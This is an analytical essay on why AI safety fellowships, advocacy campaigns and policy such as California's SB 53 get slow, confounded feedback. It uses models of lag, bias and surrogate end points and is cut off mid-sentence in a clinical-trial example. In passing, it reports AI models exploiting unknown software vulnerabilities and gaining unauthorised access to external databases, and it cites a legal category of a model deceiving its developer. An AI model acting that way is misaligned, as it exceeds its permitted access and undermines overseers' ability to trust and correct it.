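# Delayed and confounded feedback in AI safety field-building, advocacy and policy work

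## What field-building, advocacy and policy work do, and what feedback on them would be

AI safety is the field concerned with reducing the risks from artificial intelligence, above all the risk that very capable systems cause a catastrophe or escape human control. Some people in the field do technical research on AI systems. Others work on the people and institutions around the technology, through field-building, advocacy and policy work. Field-building is work to increase the number, skill or connections of people working on AI safety, for instance through courses, fellowships and grants. Advocacy means trying to change what the public, companies or officials believe or demand about AI risk. Policy work means drafting, advising on or lobbying for laws, regulations and company rules on AI.

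Field-building, advocacy and policy work affect AI risk only through what other people later do, so the people doing this work rarely find out quickly whether it helped. Feedback is information about the effect of past work that arrives in time to change later work. If a course runs every year from 2025 and its organisers discover in 2035 that the first one achieved nothing, they have learned this too late to change the courses in between.

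AI safety is a young field. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* dates the founding of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, under an earlier name, to July 2000. Nick Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence* in 2014. OpenAI started in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, both with founders who spoke of AI risk. Open Philanthropy, a large funder, made AI safety a focus area in 2016. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and that November the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

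### A fellowship, a campaign and a bill

MATS is a research fellowship with its main sites in Berkeley and London. It pairs people who want to enter AI safety with experienced researchers. For its winter 2027 cohort MATS offers twelve weeks of mentorship, $6,400 a month, a computing budget and housing. The purpose, as MATS explained in its retrospective on the winter of 2023–24, is to enlarge the supply of people who can join safety organisations, found new ones or do independent research. For that to lower AI risk, a good deal has to go right in sequence:

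1. MATS admits people who stand to gain from the programme.
2. They become better researchers, or start sooner, than they otherwise would have.
3. They find posts in which they can use what they learned.
4. Their research yields methods or findings that the field would otherwise have lacked, or got later.
5. Companies that build powerful AI systems adopt the results.
6. Those systems are then less likely to cause a catastrophe.

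Even excellent training may not lead to a job in AI safety. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at the end of 2025 and concluded that safety organisations lack senior people to supervise juniors, so they hire very selectively and turn away promising candidates. The research that trainees go on to do can also add to risk, because work that makes a model more reliable may also make it more capable. MATS lists "capabilities advancements" among the risks that a researcher with good judgement has to weigh.

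ControlAI, a non-profit, campaigns for governments to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In December 2024 its staff began writing to British parliamentarians they had no prior contact with. They briefed those who agreed to meet and asked them to sign a statement supporting binding regulation. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) sets out the steps that should follow. Lawmakers and the public would come to understand the danger, and enough governments would treat superintelligence as a threat to national security. Those governments would pass laws against building it and conclude treaties modelled on those against nuclear proliferation. They would then enforce the treaties with inspections and sanctions, so that nobody builds superintelligence.

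The campaign's results so far are near the start of that sequence. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, lgonza and a co-author counted 125 signatories by May 2026, two debates in the House of Lords and one amendment to a government bill. The amendment, on which ControlAI advised, would let ministers order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. The House of Commons had not yet considered it when the paper was written. A British statute would not bind developers working in California or China, so the plan needs the treaties.

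The bill is California's Senate Bill 53, now the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. State senator Scott Wiener introduced a stronger bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. The legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, as Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) recounts. SB 53 followed in January 2025. According to the California Legislature, three advocacy groups (Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action) backed it. Newsom signed it that September. According to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the law covers developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with revenues above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarise their risk assessments.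 All covered developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

None of these duties forbids a company from releasing a dangerous model. The law is meant to reduce risk through a series of steps. The groups help to get it passed, companies comply, officials and outsiders learn from the disclosures where practice is weak, and then either the companies improve under scrutiny or legislators write something stricter. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the aim similarly, as generating evidence that later policy can use, and notes that New York and Illinois have already adopted similar frameworks. Much of SB 53's intended benefit therefore depends on future laws.

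### Why a clinic learns faster

A clinic that tries a new drug for high blood pressure can measure its patients' blood pressure after a few weeks. It treats hundreds of patients and can randomly assign half of them to the old drug, so that the two groups differ in little else. A software company can show two versions of a sign-up page to random halves of its visitors and pick the better one within days. The fellowship, the campaign and the bill produce results more slowly and less often, and those results are harder to compare like for like.

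The lag of an action is the time between it and the first observation that bears on its effect. SB 53, for example, took effect on 1 January 2026, and in February Wiener, who introduced it, said that it was too soon to judge. The Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official reporting system when Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advised company lawyers on the new duties. The office's first yearly summary of incidents is due from January 2027, two years after SB 53 was introduced and almost three after SB 1047 was. That summary will be the first official evidence about incidents, but it will come long before anyone can judge whether the law works.

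The effect of an action is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, which is called the counterfactual. This difference is hard to measure because the counterfactual can only be estimated, not observed. MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows what they would most likely have done if the programme had not existed. 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% said alignment research with a mentor, and 21% said a job at a technology company outside alignment. ("Alignment" is the part of AI safety that aims to make systems pursue the goals their makers intend.) For a fellow who would have done the research anyway, the programme's effect is whatever it added in quality or speed, which may be much less than a whole career. Mentors would also have done other work without the programme. 74% of those surveyed said that mentoring took time from their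 projects outside MATS, and a full account would subtract the research they did not do.

Confounding occurs when something else influences both the outcome and the action, or who receives it, and so distorts the estimated effect. MATS accepted 15% of 429 applicants in that round. Of those accepted, 40% had a perfect score on a general programming test, compared with 15% of all applicants. If the fellows later outperform the rejected applicants, some of the gap existed before the program began. Confounding can also affect estimates of ControlAI's impact. AI systems became much more capable while its staff were briefing lawmakers, which could both bring a campaign more money and volunteers and make lawmakers more willing to sign.

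Because the outcome that matters is remote, organisations track proxies, which are early, measurable results such as a job placement or a poll shift. MATS states that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. Those jobs are a proxy for useful research, which is itself several steps from lower risk. ControlAI uses signatures in the same way. The passage of a bill is also a proxy, and an unreliable one, since a bill can change before it reaches the governor. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that SB 53 became law only after lobbying by the technology industry had weakened it.

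In this work it is uncertain whether an action helps or harms, whereas doctors in a clinic usually know at least which direction they are hoping for and can check it. The sign of an action is whether its total effect on AI risk is helpful or harmful, and a sign reversal occurs when that effect turns out to have the opposite sign to the one first believed. ControlAI, for example, asks politicians to treat superintelligence as a matter of national security. A government that accepts this may ban the technology, or it may decide that it must have it before its rivals do and join an AGI race. In such a race, companies or states compete to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can), and they do so with less caution. The number of signatures would be the same in both cases, at least for a while. Field-builders have similar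 worries. MATS has conceded that growing the field rapidly is a risk, particularly if powerful AI is still a long way off and slow, careful research would have been better.

### Done well, effective, or safer?

Much confusion about impact comes from conflating three questions: whether the work was done well, whether it caused the early result, and whether that result lowered the risk. An organisation can know that the answer to one is yes without knowing the answer to the next.

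Annual reports are most useful for showing whether the work was done well. MATS fellows in 2023–24 rated their likelihood of recommending the programme at 9.2 out of 10 and the mentorship at 8.1. *Annual Report 2025* from GovAI, an AI governance research centre, lists a record 74 participants in its three-month fellowship and includes Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute among the places where alumni went. ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026. Funders should want this evidence of competence and effort, but a programme could report all of it even if it had changed nobody's career.

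Evidence on causes is patchier. MATS asks its alumni what difference the fellowship made, and one of them answered that "possibly no version of this would have happened otherwise". That answer is useful, but the alumnus is guessing what would have happened without MATS. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit of such fellowships, calls MATS one of the most transparent programmes it examined, but finds that a MATS alumni survey had a 46% response rate and no comparison group, and pooled "possibly" and "probably" into a single counterfactual category. MATS describes the answers to a later survey, from 2025 with 123 respondents, as the most downstream outcome data it has, but says they are skewed towards engaged and successful alumni and treats them as an upper bound on its impact.

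ControlAI can make a better case at this stage. Roughly 48.5% of the politicians who met its staff without already supporting the campaign went on to sign. According to lgonza, only one sitting legislator anywhere had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI before the campaign, so a hundred British legislators are very unlikely to have signed unprompted. The signatures therefore appear to result from ControlAI's work. Politicians who accept a meeting are probably more open to the message than those who ignore the email, so the rate would not carry over to the rest of Parliament.

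lgonza and the co-author also set the pace of recruitment beside that of eight other British campaigns. Zero Hour, a climate campaign they consider the closest match, won 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years, where ControlAI won 125 in sixteen months. They belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, as they declare, and they chose the comparators themselves. Even if one takes the ranking at face value, it measures how fast politicians signed. What the signatures led to is a separate matter, on which the same authors say that much remains to be seen. They nonetheless conclude that further funding for ControlAI is among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction. That conclusion needs every later link in the chain to hold, and the comparison tested none of them. Their own figures give a reason for caution: over roughly the same period they found at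 least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and industry or its allies, against about one for ControlAI.

Three groups backed SB 53, but many other circumstances also helped it pass. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* traces the law back to Newsom's veto of SB 1047, a broader bill, and the expert working group he set up afterwards. The signing date doesn't show how much of the credit belongs to the groups, the senator, the working group or the earlier veto.

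The usual reports contain an argument for why the early result should have lowered the risk, but almost never an observation of whether it did. This gap is easy to miss because it is already so hard to tell whether the work caused the early result. Chris Clay, who compiled more than 600 profiles of people from nine fellowships, called counterfactual impact "The Golden Egg" and asked in January 2024 for someone to work out what proportion of fellows would have entered AI safety anyway. According to the audit, nobody seems to have done it. Even a perfect answer would show only how many extra people the fellowships brought in, not whether those people made AI safer.

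### An outcome that happens at most once

Skipping the intermediate links and waiting for the final outcome would teach very little. A catastrophe that ends or permanently cripples civilisation can happen only once, and afterwards there may be nobody able to use the lesson. If the catastrophe has not happened, the work may have succeeded, the danger may always have been smaller than people feared, something unrelated may have averted it, or it may still lie ahead.

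Even the eventual outcome would be weak evidence of whether a campaign helped. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 10% without the campaign. Its supporters think it lowers the chance to 9%, while its critics think it intensifies a race and raises the chance to 11%. An observer gives the two camps even odds, and the century then passes without a catastrophe. That outcome had a probability of 91% if the supporters were right and 89% if the critics were, so the observer's confidence in the supporters should rise from 50% to 0.91 / (0.91 + 0.89), or about 50.6%. A catastrophe would have lowered it to 45%.

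Larger effects leave more evidence, though less than one might expect. If supporters held that the campaign halved a risk of 50%, and critics that it did nothing, a century without a catastrophe would bring the same observer's confidence in the supporters' view to only 60%. The observer has only one world to study, whereas a clinic can compare groups of patients. To tell a 10% rate of complications from a 9% rate, a clinic can enrol about 13,500 patients in each of two groups and have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the conventional 5% significance level.

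That leaves smaller incidents, which are more frequent and survivable. Ziosi and colleagues report, for example, that AI models have exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. SB 53 is partly an attempt to collect reports of such incidents, and it may in time supply some of the feedback the field lacks. But a rise in reports could mean more dangerous systems, more systems in use, or companies reporting more honestly. The legal definition is also narrow. An incident counts only if it causes death or injury, if it causes harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars of damage, or if a model deceives its own developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. On a plain reading, the state's figures could exclude a case in which a model broke into an outside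 database but hurt nobody.

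## Models of delay and how much is committed before results arrive

The two-year wait between SB 53's introduction and its first official summary is a normal length for policy work and field-building. The harm from such a wait depends largely on how much more work people start in the meantime.

### Where the time goes

The steps between an action and its effect mostly happen one after another, so their durations add up. Suppose a fellow spends three months in training, nine months looking for a post, two years learning to lead research and a year on a project that matters, and a company then takes a year to adopt the result. The total is five years. These durations are invented, but they show why the 6 to 18 months sometimes cited for fellowship results can cover only early results, such as a first job or paper.

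Campaigns for legislation face delays they can't control. Legislatures meet in sessions, a governor can veto a bill, and a law usually takes effect some time after it is signed so that companies and regulators can prepare. Almost two years passed between the introduction of SB 1047 and the day SB 53 took effect. Implementation then takes more time, because an agency has to build a reporting system, companies have to write their frameworks, and somebody has to read what they file.

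Some policies also can't be fully tested until the event they were written for happens. For the British amendment on data centres, for example, that event would be an AI emergency. If such emergencies came at random, once every ten years on average, there would be a 37% chance of none in the first decade.

Each result of a programme has its own lag, so any figure for the lag must be tied to a specific result. ControlAI can count signatures within weeks, but it may wait many years to learn whether the signatories vote for a treaty.

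### The share of effort still unseen

When effort grows, recent work makes up most of the total, and recent work is exactly what nobody can judge yet. A short calculation gives the size of the problem. Let effort per year grow continuously at rate g, so that at time t it is proportional to e^(gt), and let every action take exactly L years to show its result. All effort up to the present, t = 0, adds up to the integral of e^(gt) from minus infinity to 0, which is 1/g. Only work older than L years has shown its results, and that work adds up to e^(−gL)/g. The visible share is the second total divided by the first, or e^(−gL), so the unseen share is

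1 − e^(−gL).

If effort doubles every year (g = 0.69) and results take five years to appear, about 97% of all effort so far has no visible results yet. That is $31 spent for each dollar whose results are visible. If effort grows about 28% a year (g = 0.25) with the same lag, the unseen share is about 71%, or $2.50 for each dollar with visible results.

| Growth per year | g | Unseen, 1-year lag | 2-year lag | 5-year lag | 10-year lag |
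|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 0.19 | 17% | 32% | 61% | 85% |
| 28% | 0.25 | 22% | 39% | 71% | 92% |
| 100% | 0.69 | 50% | 75% | 97% | 99.9% |

The number of people working in AI safety has grown at roughly the slower rates. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025, compared with an earlier estimate of 400 for 2022. Its fitted curves rise by 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for everyone else. If results take five years to arrive, 61% of the technical work done so far and 73% of the other work has yet to show results. The fitted rates are rough and probably too low, because the dataset counts each organisation's current staff from the year it was founded, which inflates the early totals. Comparing the 2022 and 2025 estimates gives growth of about 40% a year and raises the share of work without results to 81%, but some of that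 growth comes from counting more organisations in the later estimate.

Funding has grown much faster. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone, about as much as in all of 2025. If the 2026 total is $1 billion, 89% of the money committed over those three years will be less than two years old at the end of 2026. The work it pays for starts later still, since recipients may first have to hire people.

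Growth on this scale may continue. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Coefficient Giving said it was preparing for even larger growth in 2027 and 2028. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for the same funder, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years.

A funder can have a high unseen share without spending recklessly. If it expects dangerous AI soon, it may have no time to wait for results, and older programmes can be a guide to newer ones of the same type. They are a poorer guide when the new money funds something different. Coefficient Giving announced its 2026 figures together with Project Tailwind, a scheme to encourage more ambitious new AI safety initiatives, and results from early fellowships are of limited use in predicting how those will turn out.

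The formula also treats every lag as equal, but lags vary. Epidemiologists face the same problem when a new disease spreads, and they have a version that drops this assumption. Early in an epidemic, many patients have fallen ill too recently for anyone to know whether they will die, so dividing deaths by cases makes the disease look milder than it is. Nishiura, Klinkenberg and colleagues (2009), in *Early Epidemiological Assessment of the Virulence of Emerging Infectious Diseases*, corrected for this in data from the 2003 SARS outbreak in Hong Kong. They assumed that the time from first symptoms to death followed an exponential distribution with a mean T of 35.9 days. If cases grow at rate r, the visible share is then 1/(1 + rT). Using data up to 27 March, they estimated that 18.1% of confirmed patients would die (95% interval 10.5% to 28.1%), and the final figure was 17.2%.

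*Delay-Adjusted Age-Specific COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates in a High Testing Setting* gives the visible share of outcomes as the integral of e^(−rs)f(s) over all delays s, where r is the growth rate and f(s) is any distribution of delays. If effort doubles yearly and lags are exponentially distributed with a mean of five years, 78% of outcomes are still unseen, compared with 97% if every lag were exactly five years, because some results arrive early.

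It helps less than it seems to, though. The SARS correction works because the researchers had a reasonable estimate of the delays and could treat patients with known outcomes as representative of the rest. Nobody has measured the distribution of delays for AI safety work, and its quick results may differ in kind from its slow ones. A fellow's first paper may appear within a year, while any contribution to an AGI race could take a decade to notice. If a programme's benefits tend to come early and its harms late, the visible 22% will look better than the whole.

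### How many episodes reveal a sign

Even after results arrive, one result rarely settles whether a type of action helps or harms. An episode is one complete attempt, such as a bill that becomes law, takes effect and is evaluated. Suppose the true effect per episode is either +μ (helpful) or −μ (harmful), and an observer thinks the two are equally likely. The observer measures x, which is the true effect plus random noise, with standard deviation σ, from everything else that happened.

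By Bayes' rule, each normally distributed measurement adds 2μx/σ² to the logarithm of the odds in favour of +μ. If +μ is the truth, x averages μ, so an episode adds 2(μ/σ)² on average. After n independent episodes, the expected log-odds for the true sign are

2n(μ/σ)².

Odds of 20 to 1, or about 95% confidence, correspond to log-odds of 3.0. Reaching those odds takes about 6 episodes if the effect is half as large as the noise (μ/σ = 0.5) and about 37 if it is a fifth as large. The number of episodes needed is inversely proportional to the square of μ/σ, so halving the ratio quadruples that number.

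After 6 episodes at a ratio of 0.5, or 37 at 0.2, there is still an 11% chance that the evidence will, by chance, favour the wrong sign. The model also assumes an unusually well-informed observer, who knows the exact size of the effect and of the noise and is unsure only of the effect's direction.

Judging by SB 53, an episode takes roughly two years, if we generously count its first official summary as a verdict. If reformers waited for each episode to end before starting another, 6 episodes would take 12 years and 37 would take 74. If a verdict took five years, they would take 30 and 185 years. If reformers instead started a new episode every year, still with five years to each verdict, the sixth verdict would arrive after 10 years and the thirty-seventh after 41. By then they would have started several more episodes without yet knowing whether those helped or did harm.

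Fifty American states could supply fifty episodes at once only if their results were independent. New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks similar to California's, and AI companies release much the same models in every state, so a surprise in one state is likely to be a surprise in the others. If the noise in any two states has a correlation of 0.2, fifty states provide as much information as 4.6 independent ones. Adding more states could never raise that above 5, which is still short of the 6 needed in the easier example. More data also does not remove bias that pushes every episode in the same direction.

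### How people handle delay in the laboratory

The calculations so far assume an observer who reasons perfectly. People do much worse, at least in experiments with delayed feedback. The best-known of these experiments is the beer distribution game, which MIT developed to teach management students about economic dynamics. Sterman (1987) analysed 11 games with 44 players, both MIT students and business executives, in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, which *Management Science* published in 1989.

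Four players run a beer supply chain as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week they fill the orders they receive and place orders with the next player up the chain, but the beer takes at least three or four weeks to arrive. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and a case owed to a customer costs $1. The players may not communicate, and only the retailer sees what customers order. Customers order four cases a week until week 5 and eight a week from then on, and nothing else disturbs the system.

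The average team ran up costs of $2,028. A simple ordering rule using the same limited information would have cost $204. Most players ran out of beer, ordered heavily, and then had far too much in stock. Factory orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, although customers never ordered more than eight.

To find out why, Sterman fitted each player's orders to this rule:

order = expected demand + a × (target − stock − b × beer already on order)

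The number *a* measures how strongly a player reacts to a shortage, and *b* is the fraction of the beer on order that the player takes into account. A player with *b* = 1 counts all of it, and one with *b* = 0 counts none of it until it arrives. On average *b* was 0.34, and only five of the 44 players exceeded two thirds, so players kept reordering beer that was already on its way.

Afterwards Sterman asked the players to sketch what customers had ordered. Most drew orders rising steeply and then collapsing, and they blamed this pattern for their losses. Many thought better demand forecasts would have prevented the losses, but the problem was their own ordering.

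Something similar may happen in AI safety. MATS found that organisations are short of senior researchers, and training them takes years. A funder who keeps adding courses until the shortage ends may end up paying for too many. Sterman thought real firms keep track of their own orders, but suggested that in many markets they don't know how much their competitors have on order. Several funders responding separately to one shortage would have the same problem.

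Lack of information can't fully explain such mistakes. Sterman's *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* describes a second experiment, in which 49 people each managed investment for a simulated industry. They included economists and company presidents, they could see every variable, and they had no time limit. Demand from outside the industry rose once, from 450 units to 500. The score measured the average gap between the capacity they needed and the capacity they had, and the mean score was 31 times the optimum (23 times without one extreme case). Only four people brought the system back into balance before the end.

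Practice can help people handle delayed feedback. Fu and Gonzalez, at Carnegie Mellon University, had people play the beer game repeatedly and found, contrary to earlier results, that they improved significantly. But those players could repeat the same game, whereas policy advocates can't rerun California's 2024 legislative session with a different bill.

None of this measures how well organisations learn. The beer game lasts about 90 minutes, each player stakes a dollar, and the rules forbid the conversations that might help an organisation catch its error. Real managers have more time, information and analytical tools, as Sterman acknowledged, though their information is also noisier and they have other things to do. He found similar swings in American industrial production from 1947 to 1987, when output of materials varied by 10% around its trend and consumer goods by 6.2%. That fits his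 account, but swings in production can have many causes. He left it to studies of actual firms to determine how far managers make the same mistakes.

The beer game is easier than AI safety work in one respect. Its players see their stock every week and know that ordering more beer will eventually give them more beer. The experiments therefore show how people cope with delay when they know the direction of their actions' effects, but not whether people would notice if they had the direction wrong.

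The psychologist Robin Hogarth's distinction between kind and wicked learning environments covers that harder case. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) separates the setting where people learn from the setting where they use what they learned. An environment is kind if the two match closely, apart from random error, and wicked if they differ systematically, so that experience teaches the wrong lesson. The paper retells the story of a New York physician in the early twentieth century who was famous for spotting typhoid before its symptoms were clear. His diagnoses always proved right because he was infecting his patients, carrying the disease on his hands from one to the next as he felt their tongues.

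More experience would only have made that doctor more confident. Hogarth and his co-authors note that larger samples may not help when a mismatch is systematic. In another of their examples, a personnel manager trusts a test that worked on past applicants without realising that the applicant pool has changed. Environments can be more or less kind, and prediction can be harder in a kind but very noisy environment than in a mildly wicked one. AI safety work looks wicked in several ways, since feedback is late, often missing, and drawn from conditions that may no longer hold.

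### When the situation changes before the lesson arrives

How quickly those conditions change depends on the measure. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version that requires 80% success.

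At one doubling every four months, a two-year policy episode spans six doublings, a 64-fold increase. A five-year lag spans fifteen doublings, an increase of more than 30,000-fold. The five-year figure is useless as a forecast, because trends change and METR already considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. But it does show that a five-year lag extends far beyond what today's measurements can describe.

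Some of this change has already happened since Newsom signed SB 53. OpenAI released GPT-5 the month before the signing, and METR's January table gives it a time horizon of 214 minutes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) puts an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR evaluated the model in March 2026, when the law had been in force for less than three months.

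Research can become outdated just as fast. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve. When it was released in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5%. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard set-up. A fellow who began a project in the spring on why models fail these puzzles could have finished it after the best model could already solve most of them.

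Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, gives a steadier picture. In a September 2026 data insight, Epoch AI found that the index had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, it would rise about 70 points in five years, compared with about 41 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

Lessons about people probably stay valid longer than lessons about AI models. How British parliamentarians respond to an unexpected email, or whether trainees benefit from a mentor, may change little in five years, while the tests that reveal a dangerous capability and the tasks a junior researcher can usefully do may change within months. Hogarth and colleagues acknowledge that a changing environment can still be kind if people can infer the pattern of change from the past, as they do with the seasons. METR's trend might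 allow this for AI capabilities, as long as it lasts. No comparable trend exists for how governments will react to systems far more capable than those they have seen, and much advocacy and policy work depends on that reaction.

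## Models of confounding and how visible success can hide harm

Waiting for more results helps only if those results are right on average. More results average out random errors, but not the errors from confounding, which are in the same direction every time.

### More data, more confidence in the wrong answer

The average of n measurements of an effect is

true effect + bias + noise.

The noise has a standard deviation of σ/√n, so it shrinks as data accumulates, but the bias stays the same size. Suppose a harmful action has a true effect of −1 and confounding adds a bias of +2. With more data, the estimate approaches +1, which makes the action look helpful. With σ = 10, the chance of the harmful action looking helpful is as follows.

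| Measurements | Chance that the harmful action looks helpful, no bias | Same chance, bias of +2 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 31% | 69% |
| 100 | 16% | 84% |
| 400 | 2% | 98% |
| 900 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

More data corrects an early mistake if the data are unbiased. A small biased study may get the right answer by chance, but a large one almost never will. The large study's margin of error will also be narrow, because the usual margin covers only random noise.

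In the earlier model of policy episodes, if bias raises the measured effect of a harmful action by twice the size of its true effect, the action produces the same measurements as an equally helpful one would without bias. The observer then becomes confident that the action helps, as quickly as if it really did.

A bias reverses the sign of an estimate only if it runs against the true effect and is larger than it. If an evaluator could show that the bias was no bigger than 0.5, a precise estimate of +1 would be good evidence of benefit. To show that limit, the evaluator has to know where the bias comes from.

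### Four sources of confounding

People who are already interested are more likely to take up most of what advocates and field-builders offer. In an invented town of 1,000 people, 200 already worry about AI. A campaign holds a public talk, and half of the worried people come, along with 5% of the others. Over the next month, 30% of the worried people and 2% of the others write to their representative, whether or not they heard the talk. As a result, 22% of the audience write, compared with 5% of those who stayed at home. The audience was about four times as likely to write, even though the talk had no effect. If the talk had instead put people off and cut the audience's rate by a fifth, the audience would still have been more than three times as likely to write.

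In this town, worry is the only relevant difference between people, so comparing equally worried people would solve the problem. Real audiences also differ in free time, political contacts and much else that nobody records. Fellowships face the same difficulty when they compare the people they admitted with everyone else.

A striking AI release can prompt both an advocacy campaign and the policy changes that advocates might credit to it. The Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause, for example, may have helped to bring about the Bletchley Park summit. But ChatGPT had already given the institute a reason to write and the British government a reason to worry, so the summit could have followed even if the letter had no influence. A simple comparison of the months before and after a campaign would count the effects of the release as effects of the campaign.

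One remedy is to compare places that saw the same release but had different campaigns. Spillovers, where an action in one group also affects the other, can bias this comparison. Suppose a campaign in Manchester raises concern there by 10 points, and by 8 points in Leeds because people there read about it. Comparing the cities gives an effect of only 2 points. Spillovers can also inflate an estimate. Suppose safety organisations have 20 vacancies, and a course helps its graduates win 15 of them instead of 10, leaving 5 instead of 10 for people who didn't take it. Graduates then get ten more jobs than the others, but the course hasn't increased the number of people hired.

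Spillovers are especially hard to measure when the suspected harm is an AGI race, because a race endangers everyone. If a publicity campaign in Manchester leads an investor in California to put more money into AI, the danger rises equally in Manchester and Leeds. Even a large, careful comparison of the two cities would find no difference in risk, because the only untreated comparison would be a world without the campaign.

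Opponents' reactions create a different problem. Suppose a campaign raises a bill's chance of passing by 8 percentage points, and an industry group reacts with lobbying that lowers it by 6. The campaign's total effect is 2 points, but an evaluator who measures it before the industry reacts will find 8. An evaluator who measures it afterwards but holds the industry's lobbying constant will also find 8. Holding lobbying constant is a standard way to remove confounding, but here it removes part of the campaign's effect. It would be correct if the industry would have lobbied just as hard without the campaign. The right method therefore depends on why opponents acted, and they have little reason to explain that. For instance, industry lobbying weakened SB 53, but it is hard to say whether a quieter campaign for the bill would have provoked less lobbying.

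### When the proxy improves and the outcome gets worse

Even if an evaluator avoids all these errors and measures the campaign's effect on public concern exactly, the campaign may still do harm. Medical statisticians have studied this possibility because drug trials often use a surrogate end point, such as cholesterol level or tumour size, in place of survival. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, showed that a treatment can make the true outcome worse even when it improves the surrogate and improving the surrogate improves the true outcome. They named this the surrogate paradox. Knowing the direction of both links is therefore not enough to predict the direction of the total effect.

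An invented campaign shows how. It raises public concern about AI by 10 points, and each point lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, for example by making strict laws easier to pass. The publicity also convinces investors that AI will be enormously powerful, and the money they put in raises the risk by 2 points. The net effect on risk is

10 × (−0.1) + 2 = +1.

Both links in the campaign's plan work as intended. An evaluator who multiplied the poll result by 0.1 would report that the campaign had cut the risk by 1 point, when it had raised the risk by 1 point. The campaign breaks even when the investment effect is 1, and the evaluator can't tell from the poll whether the effect is above or below that.

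Larger gains in the polls may even accompany greater harm. If doubling the campaign's size doubled both effects, concern would rise by 20 points and the risk by 2. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* describes a similar pattern in cancer treatment. If a drug's lethal toxicity grows in proportion to the benefit it brings through the surrogate, larger improvements in the surrogate might not lengthen anyone's life.

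The paradox can arise in other ways too. In 2013 the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele discussed conditions that rule it out. As *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* recounts, he proposed three questions for judging a surrogate:

- Might the treatment have a harmful direct effect on the outcome that bypasses the surrogate? The investment in the example above is such an effect.
- Might something else explain why the surrogate and the outcome go together? Countries with more public concern about AI might have safer AI industries only because both reflect a long tradition of strong regulators. Raising concern in a country without such regulators might then do nothing for safety, or might lead voters to demand a national AGI project.
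- Might the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those in whom the surrogate matters? Suppose a campaign persuades 20 politicians who have no say over AI policy, and irritates 5 ministers who do, so that they care less about the risk than before. Average concern goes up, and concern does lower risk wherever ministers feel it, but the campaign has made things worse.

If the answer to each is "probably not", the surrogate deserves more trust. These answers rest on judgement, but *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) sets out formal conditions that exclude the paradox. The surrogate must go with better outcomes, the treatment must not worsen the surrogate, and treated people must do at least as well as untreated people with the same value of the surrogate. For the campaign, the last condition means that a world with the campaign must have no more risk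 than a world without it where public concern is the same. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) offers criteria that researchers can test on observed data, but they can't do so here because the outcome that matters has never occurred.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996), Fleming and DeMets called the suppression of ventricular arrhythmia a classic example of an unreliable surrogate. Heart-attack survivors often have these irregular extra beats from the lower chambers of the heart. The beats are associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of cardiac death, so doctors reasoned that suppressing them would save lives. Three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) suppressed them effectively. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the drugs for patients with life-threatening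 or severe arrhythmias, and eventually more than 200,000 Americans a year took them, although no trial had yet tested whether they reduced deaths.

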